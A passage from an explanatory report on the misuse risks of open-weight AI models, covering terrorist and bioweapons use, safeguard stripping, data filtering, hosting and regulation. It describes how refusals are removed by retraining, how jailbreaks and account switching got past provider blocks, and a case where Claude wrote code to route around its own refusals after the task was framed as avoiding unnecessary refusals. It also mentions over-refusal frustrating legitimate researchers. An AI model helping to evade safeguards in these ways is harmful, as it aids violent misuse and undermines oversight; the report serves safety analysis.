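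The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The two stripped models and two from Mistral did worst. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, and it does not want a ban on open models. But the sample included only four closed models, and the ranking shows how models behave as their developers supply them. Anyone can download Falcon3 and try to remove its refusals, which nobody outside Anthropic can do to Claude. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how much care each developer took than of how safe it is to publish a model's weights.

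Developers also seem to have prepared for the most obvious questions. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. The low figure for chemical weapons is more worrying than the one for knives, because a person planning a knife attack needs little advice.

### Plots and attacks involving AI

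Tech Against Terrorism also counts more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" to an attacker or plotter. The organisation links these cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. The tally includes "mass violence" as well as terrorism, so some attackers may have had no political aim.

The best-known cases involve ChatGPT. Las Vegas police said Matthew Livelsberger used it to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. DW reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used it to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates. DW also reports that British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for not reporting the violent ChatGPT activity of an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting there.

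| Case | Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Planning an explosion |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Writing a manifesto |
| British Columbia, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Allegedly planning a school shooting |
| Boko Haram, Nigeria | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek | Weapons, tactics and reviews of attacks |

A death can be linked to AI even if AI did little to cause it. The Finnish boy had help with his manifesto, but the manifesto itself injured no one, and he could have written it alone. Las Vegas police considered some of ChatGPT's answers crucial to Livelsberger's plan, but he killed himself shortly before the blast, so those answers did not cause his death. Nobody has worked out how many of the 70 people would have survived if the attackers had only had a search engine.

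The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, by their account, both of the group's main factions had set up units to question AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. They said foreign jihadists brought laptops and taught selected fighters to get around refusals. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and learned with AI's help that 20 could sometimes be enough.

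Former members also said that AI had made their explosives more powerful. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out, and she did not measure how much it improved the group's abilities. Her evidence is former members' recollections, and they may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. Even so, 27 people described specialised units, which suggests that the group's use of AI went beyond casual experiments by a few fighters.

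Meta AI and DeepSeek are built on open-weight models, but the units managed user accounts and paid subscriptions, so they seem to have used the companies' own services. When a provider blocked one account, they switched to another. A provider could not have blocked a model running on their own computer, but none of these reports mentions one. At the time of the training, between 2023 and 2025, hosted chatbots were probably better and easier to use than any model the group could have run on a laptop.

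In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found more plots and attacks involving AI than in earlier years, mostly with freely available products. The uses included learning about weapons, picturing the attack and refining tactics. But ordinary people also used AI much more in 2025, so more plots and attacks would have involved it even if it had given terrorists no advantage, as happened when smartphones spread.

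### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that a lack of information seldom stops a terrorist. Attackers also need money, materials, patience, secrecy and people they can trust, none of which a chatbot supplies. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could use them in a serious attack. Later, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles, which are cheap and reliable and need no research.

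Governments have also been wrong about terrorists and technology before. President Barack Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks. As of May 2026, nobody could confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have been quicker to adopt new ways of communicating, such as television and social media, than new ways of attacking.

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI, but does not expect it to cause many more attacks or make them more successful. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Hadley accepts that a determined person will find most information eventually. He worries more about speed and about a chatbot's ability to coach and encourage someone, which a manual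 cannot do.

The preference for simple tools could also lead terrorists to open models. A small stripped model is free, runs without an account and leaves no record with a provider. Broekaert and Clarke, who want a "sober understanding" of what AI offers Islamic State, say counterterrorism agencies should not overlook two problems, open-source models and a rare event with extreme consequences. Terrorists could quickly move to models they run themselves if providers became much better at catching them, but so far they have had little need to.

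The sceptics' case is convincing for conventional attacks, where terrorists already have methods that work. Biological attacks are different because very few people have the skills for them. If a model could supply even some of those skills, the long record of failed biological attacks would be a poor basis for predicting future ones.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. OpenAI did not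 release the altered model.

The results show why testers should examine altered versions of a model as well as the one its developer publishes. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

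OpenAI rates a model as "High" biological risk if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On another set of tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same, and the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

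According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level. On most tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk minimal, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so those models could probably have scored higher. The gap between gpt-oss and what was already available was therefore probably smaller than it looked, which supports OpenAI's decision to release it. The choice of o3 as the closed model for comparison is less reassuring, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The test also included no beginners, so it measured the model's knowledge and not how much a person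 could do with it. And OpenAI was judging its own model, although it published enough detail for others to criticise the method.

### Later open models

The gpt-oss results are 16 months old. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so it isn't safe to assume that a model from 2026 would also fall below the High level.

Closed models provide indirect evidence of the risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its models from 2025 were far from being able to meaningfully help a skilled person carry out dangerous biological research. The company can no longer say this with confidence about its current models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

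The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking tests about four months after Opus 4.6 was released. If biological ability spread at the same speed, an open-weight model could have matched Opus 4.6 in biology by the summer of 2026. But a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology, especially if its developer left dangerous material out of its training data. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 the way gpt-oss was tested, with refusals removed and extra training in biology, would provide much better evidence than guessing from the lag in hacking.

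Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It says this was a precaution, taken because its tests no longer let it rule out the risk. This does not mean the tests had shown that the danger was real.

Governments are better placed than terrorists to exploit the largest open models, because they have laboratories and trained staff and can afford the hardware. A small group with one laptop would be limited to a much weaker model and would still have to do the laboratory work.

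### Claude and biological research

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It believes no other company had published such evidence from its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. Some news coverage claimed more than Anthropic did. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes the models "being used to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not establish.

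In the first case, Claude refused to help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave hidden access to American models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this switching, because the operator presented the task as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

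Anthropic does not say whether any of those other models were open-weight and running on the operator's own servers, where no provider could have seen the questions.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards limited how much Claude helped, but they did not stop the research or the researcher's use of Claude.

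The filters did less in the other three cases. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop both painkillers and poisons, and one of them told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the substances were. The filters mostly let these conversations through because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from getting help with known weapons, not to judge the aims of experts doing new research.

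The cases suggest that monitoring lets a provider notice patterns it could not see if the model ran on a private computer, such as a civilian proposal with a military address. The provider can then ban users, warn other companies and push people towards weaker models. But it often cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher by reading their questions. Resellers hide who the customer is, and some business services keep no record of the conversation. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

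Detecting a danger also does not help unless the company acts on it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that OpenAI had not contacted local police about a mass shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, although the company's safety team had recommended doing so.

Anthropic also examined a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. The company had reasons to look vigilant that September, since it was preparing to sell shares and, as WDBO points out, one of its researchers had just resigned over its approach to safety. But much of what it disclosed was unflattering, including the fact that the operator came back within days.

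The same publication describes armed groups and militaries using Claude for conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. The cell had already built simulation software that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned it. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military used Claude to build software for choosing targets in electronic warfare, and connected it to another model running on an internal network. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical and biological ones. The cases so far support this, since the weapons violent people have actually used AI for are conventional.

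### From an attempt to mass casualties

A biological attack can fail at many points. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers in turn how many people have the means and the intention to attack, whether they can make the weapon, and whether they can use it successfully. The number of deaths then depends mainly on whether the disease spreads.

Suppose somebody attempts a biological attack once every two years. The attacker has a 2 percent chance of making the weapon and, if that works, a 20 percent chance of releasing it successfully. One successful release in ten starts an epidemic, which kills 5 million people. The chance of an epidemic is then 1 in 5,000 each year, and the average toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance of making the weapon to 10 percent, the average would rise to 5,000 deaths a year. The chance of ten years without an epidemic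 would still be 99 percent.

All these figures are invented, and the true ones could be very different. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how smaller wars could affect catastrophic terrorism, warns that the real effect could be lower than it estimates or significantly higher, particularly for biological attacks. But the example shows how a model could make the world much more dangerous without anyone noticing for a decade.

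Much of the argument is about the second stage. Sceptics say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb in 2011. His case shows that a determined amateur can overcome the barrier, but it doesn't show that AI lowers it, because it happened long before ChatGPT. Growing a virus may also take different skills from making an explosive.

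*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on October 15, 2026, imagines that an attack has already happened and works backward to its causes. Casper, Juelich and their co-authors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen.

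Such predictions are useful to have in writing because, after an attack, almost everyone will be able to find an old warning that seems to fit. But they concern how the first major attack will happen, so a decade without one would neither confirm nor refute them.

Terrorism and biological weapons are a larger harm than the crimes people already commit with AI, but a smaller one than the end of humanity. A bombing or a school shooting is a near-term harm that society survives. An engineered epidemic could kill far more people than any terrorist attack so far, and current models or those expected soon might make one more likely. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of experts separately about smaller disasters and about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of the world's population. Even a catastrophe that killed 10 percent,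 about 820 million people, would not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild.

People who put extinction first and people who put present victims first therefore both have reasons to care about biological weapons. They may still disagree about how governments should respond to a first attack. Alexander expects a small attack to serve as an early warning and lead governments to ban open models. The Breaking Defense article warns of a similar reaction, with hasty and heavy-handed rules. However, the first successful attack with a contagious disease might not be small.

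## What safeguards, hosts and laws can still control

Governments and companies can act before a disaster, but people disagree about how much they can do. Some think the only decision that matters is whether to publish a model's weights, because anyone can strip the safeguards afterwards. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Others expect powerful open models to keep coming, so they look for ways to reduce the risk before and after release. Casper takes this second view. He and his co-authors accept that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so they hope to make removing them difficult enough that fewer people succeed.

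A modest obstacle can be useful against people with little skill or patience, though it won't stop a government laboratory. The possible measures also differ in who pays for them and whether they affect copies that people already have.

| Measure | Harm it mainly reduces | Who bears the cost | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Casual misuse | Developers, and users with legitimate requests | Present in ordinary copies, but easy to remove |
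| Filtering training data | Biological weapons | Developers and scientists | Built into new models only |
| Delayed release | Hacking | Developers and waiting users | None |
| Removal by hosts | Casual use of stripped models, fake sexual images | Hosts, makers and researchers | None |
| Monitoring by cloud companies | Hacking with large models | Cloud companies and their customers | Only copies on their machines |
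| Protecting targets | Hacking, fraud and biological attacks | Possible victims, banks and suppliers | Works whichever copy an attacker uses |
| Rules for developers | Harm from future large models | Developers | Almost none |
| Laws against the crimes themselves | Fraud, sexual abuse and attacks | Offenders, police and courts | Apply to anyone the police can identify |

### Why refusal training is shallow

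A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and teaches the model to turn down certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares such late training to a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A little further training can undo the refusals and make those abilities usable again.

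A small part of a model's internal machinery can also determine whether it refuses, according to a 2024 paper by Arditi and his colleagues that Stokel-Walker describes. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters in the main test of *TamperBench*, a study led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI. They altered every model so that it complied with harmful requests and kept most of its abilities.

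Researchers have tried to make safeguards more tamper-resistant, meaning better able to survive deliberate changes to the weights. One approach, "unlearning", trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). Anyone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost.

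Developers can also publish a separate filter alongside a model. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released a small open-weight program that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company running a customer-service chatbot might well use it, but a criminal can leave it out.

Refusal training is still useful against people who use a model without modifying it, and some developers could do much more of it. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Better refusals would deter some impulsive users, but they would also cause more frustration for security staff and scientists whose work looks suspicious.

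### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Someone who strips a model cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the research group EleutherAI, the British AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore tried removing risky biology before training began. Their full filter worked as follows:

1. The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology.
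2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two, which was about 92 percent of them.
3. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples.
4. They discarded the documents that scored above a set threshold and kept the others.
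5. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained, making up the lost volume with other text.

The word search takes little computing, but it may catch both a hospital leaflet and a paper on making a virus more dangerous, because both mention pathogens. The classifier is meant to tell them apart, and it used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, which was 8 to 9 percent of the training documents.

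The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, then tested them on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

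The researchers next retrained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words), more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly broke one of the best earlier defences. Filtering could therefore also help companies avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for ordinary purposes.

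The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was included. A user could do the same with a textbook, or connect the model to a search engine. Another defence made models worse at using the supplied information, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

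O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search engine can also search without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single, easily found fact, but less so for a long project, where an expert knows what to look for and which sources to trust. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model that is ignorant of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it.

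Filtering also works much better against some harms than others. Advanced virology is precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove much of it. Fraud and propaganda need little more than fluent writing, which any useful language model must be able to produce. Hacking is harder to classify because the same knowledge helps people attack and repair software, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. They also note that a filter OpenAI tried on gpt-oss proved ineffective, so even in biology the result may depend on how the developer filters the data.

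### How much it costs to put the knowledge back

The computing needed to undo the filter is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10 hours on a single data-centre processor. At $5 an hour, that run would cost about $50.

The right text may be much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection whose makers reported spending over $200,000 on it and related tests. That collection is a fairly harmless substitute, and anyone teaching a model about real weapons would need experts to find and check the material. This could be a serious obstacle for a lone attacker but not for a government with a weapons programme. Nobody knows whether a smaller or lower-quality collection would be enough.

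Maiwald and colleagues, who included staff of the AI Security Institute, tested a case where suitable data was readily available. They studied protein language models, which predict missing parts of a protein as ordinary language models predict words. Biologists use these models for research, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. Retraining on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost $47 to $79 for models of the largest size.

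Filtering was therefore a weak safeguard for these models. It may work better for language models if the removed text is hard to assemble, but the computing needed to undo it offers little protection in either case.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents. This keeps the rest of a useful article that contains one dangerous passage. They filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which matters because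 a model might need to recognise a subject to decline it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, were as follows.

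| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 tokens |
| The same filter, followed by unlearning | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering words and parts of words | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest models. If that trend continued, suppression might give large models substantial protection. But restoring the knowledge still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.6 million words, or roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. This figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery.

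All of these methods leave legitimate users with a less knowledgeable model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al., 2026) offers a partial solution. The researchers confined a model's knowledge of a risky subject to a removable part, so a single training run produced versions with and without that knowledge. A developer could publish the limited version and offer the full one to vetted scientists through a closed service. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method worked as well as filtering, and it worked much better than filtering when the researchers had labelled only some of the risky text.

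The largest of these experimental models is still much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering weakened larger models more, as did Maiwald and colleagues. However, larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters. For now, filtering is a promising way to make a future model less useful for biological weapons, but it doesn't affect the capable models that people have already downloaded.

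### Problems that researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, from choosing the training data to tracing a model after its release. Several concern testing. As of March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile retraining before release. Developers have no standard set of attacks to test against. If a regulator required testing against only one or two attacks, a developer could build a defence that stopped those and failed against others.

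Researchers also lack good ways to trace models. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or its output. Users can turn off watermarks that are added by the program that generates the text, but watermarks built into the weights are harder to remove. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model came from the other. Such methods would help investigators work out who made a model found on a criminal's computer, but would be much less useful for tracing a phishing email when they don't have the model that wrote it.

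A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a private server. Users would then need the server every time they ran the model, so the developer could watch for misuse before deciding whether to publish everything. But attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. The constant exchange with the server also slows the model and removes the privacy that attracts many people to open models.

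In his talk, Casper complains that developers report their safety measures sparsely and inconsistently. This makes it hard to learn whether a precaution reduced any real harm. Better reporting would cost developers much less than retraining a model, and it would not restrict users.

### Delaying the weights

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it withheld the weights for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests. It also released the weights of a smaller version, with 320 billion parameters, while the larger one was still unavailable.

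Delaying the release of a model's weights by two weeks can help software developers who act quickly. Firefox releases updates weekly, so its developers could use the new model to find a flaw and release a fix before attackers had the weights. Many hospitals need far longer to install fixes. A delay would do little about fraud, because older models already write good scam messages, and two weeks is too short to prepare for a new disease.

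The delay probably cost Z.ai little revenue, since customers could already pay to use the model through its service. Researchers who needed the weights had to wait, but that is a minor drawback if defenders used the time well. Z.ai could show whether they did by publishing how many serious flaws its partners found and how many they fixed before the release.

GLM-5.3 still lacked strong safeguards after the testing. In September, Anthropic's researchers found that simple jailbreaks usually worked on it, and Stokel-Walker reports that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in separate tests. By early October, someone had posted a stripped version on Hugging Face and advertised it for offensive hacking. Delaying a release gives defenders a head start but has no further effect once the weights are out.

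### What hosts remove

Hugging Face took that version of GLM-5.3 down. The company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, because a model that never refuses could do all of these things, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them.

Hugging Face seems to apply it unevenly. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. Other makers were openly advertising models for offensive hacking, and one claimed that its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one such model and left others. Its decisions matter more now that Nvidia has agreed to buy it, because Nvidia also sells the processors these models run on.

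Hugging Face has had similar trouble with sexual images. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made explicitly for producing pornographic images of female celebrities, which the company's content policy forbids. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company has models scanned for malicious code. This scan helps protect the downloader's computer, but it cannot detect whether a model will help the downloader harm someone else.

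Outside pressure can change a host's behaviour. In May 2025, payment processors pushed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models that depict real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Civitai had given makers a short notice period before removing their models, which also gave everyone else time to copy them. A sudden removal agreed among several hosts would probably have worked better, but it would have given makers with a fair complaint less chance to object.

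A clearer policy could follow GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, under which the company judges a project by how its maker has configured and marketed it, what its instructions contain, which sites it links to and what help the maker gives users. This avoids treating every unrestricted program as a weapon. But if a host relies too much on marketing, makers can escape the rule by changing a model's name and description. Hugging Face could also test what the models do, although Casper and colleagues warn that testing thousands of models is expensive and that new ones keep appearing.

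Hosts can also restrict a model without deleting it. When people use GitHub to deliver code for an attack, the company usually puts the code behind a login, contacts the owner where possible and allows an appeal, according to GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits*. Requiring a login to download a stripped model would be a small burden on security researchers and would give the host a record of who downloaded it, unless people used false names.

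Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. This difference is the best argument for hosts to act. Taking a model down stops people who would not bother to search elsewhere, and they may include many who want to humiliate a classmate or frighten a former partner. Skilled criminals will lose very little, since other people keep copies of popular models.

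### Companies that run the models

Cloud companies have more control over the largest models, because most people have to rent the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 19 processors, which would cost about $1,800 a day at $4 an hour each. The cloud company could shut off those processors even if the customer were running a stripped copy.

How much a hosting company can see depends on the service it sells. If it rents out processors, it normally knows how much computing a customer uses but does not read the requests. A company that sells answers from a model handles every request and can look for patterns, such as attempts to break into many organisations at once. Requiring processor-rental companies to monitor requests too would expose their customers' private medical, legal and commercial work. Identity checks would be less intrusive, although criminals sometimes use stolen cards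 or hijacked accounts.

Current checks are weak. No provider stopped Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI when they used GLM-5.3 through paid services in their Firefox experiment, and some sellers of stripped models ask for no identification. A legal duty to check customers would therefore greatly affect some sellers, but would be hard to enforce against companies abroad.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not have covered customers who only ran a finished model. A rule aimed at misuse of open models would have to cover running them too, perhaps only above a certain amount of computing so that small customers could stay anonymous.

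Such a duty would not affect the small models that are good enough for phishing, sexual role-play or CopyCop's fake news, because they run on ordinary computers. Monitoring by cloud companies is best suited to large hacking campaigns, where criminals want the strongest model and a lot of computing power.

### Protecting the targets of attack

When a company fixes a security flaw or a bank stops a suspicious payment, the protection works whether the attacker is using an open, closed or stripped model. These protections don't depend on finding the attacker's copy of the model, so they are the main way to reduce harm from models that are already public.

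Open models can help with this work. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both seem right, since automated defences can spread quickly among companies that install them, while hospitals with old equipment remain exposed. Public money would probably help those hospitals more than another free model would.

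The useful controls on fraud mostly apply at the moment of payment. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to repay customers whom fraudsters trick into transferring money, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment, whichever model wrote the fraudster's messages. Such rules may mean more questions and delays for honest customers, and they don't help people who pay in cryptocurrency.

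Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a working biological weapon. Better disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment would also limit outbreaks, including natural ones. These measures take years to put in place and cost far more than filtering a training set, but they do not require every developer to take part.

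Sexual images are the hardest case for this approach because the victim can do almost nothing in advance. Websites can remove copies and schools can respond quickly, but by then the victim has been harmed.

### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that makes some businesses seek separate permission does not meet this condition, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

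The exemptions do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly four times the threshold. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens took 7 × 10^23, about 7% of the threshold.

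Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that helps developers meet these duties. For open models, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will use the model, because developers can hardly monitor it afterward.

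The Act is weakest on models stripped of safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Even the long retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The people who make and share stripped copies therefore fall outside these rules, though other laws may apply to them.

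From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open model could comply by taking down its own copy, but it could not retrieve the copies on other people's computers. For open models, the threat of a fine before release is therefore much more useful than the power to order a recall.

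### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026, but executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind private developers only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The White House also reviews leading models for hacking risk, and officials reportedly decided in August to include the strongest open models. These reviews are voluntary, so a developer that wants to publish quickly can decline.

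Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law has a general exemption for open models or requires developers to get permission before publishing weights.

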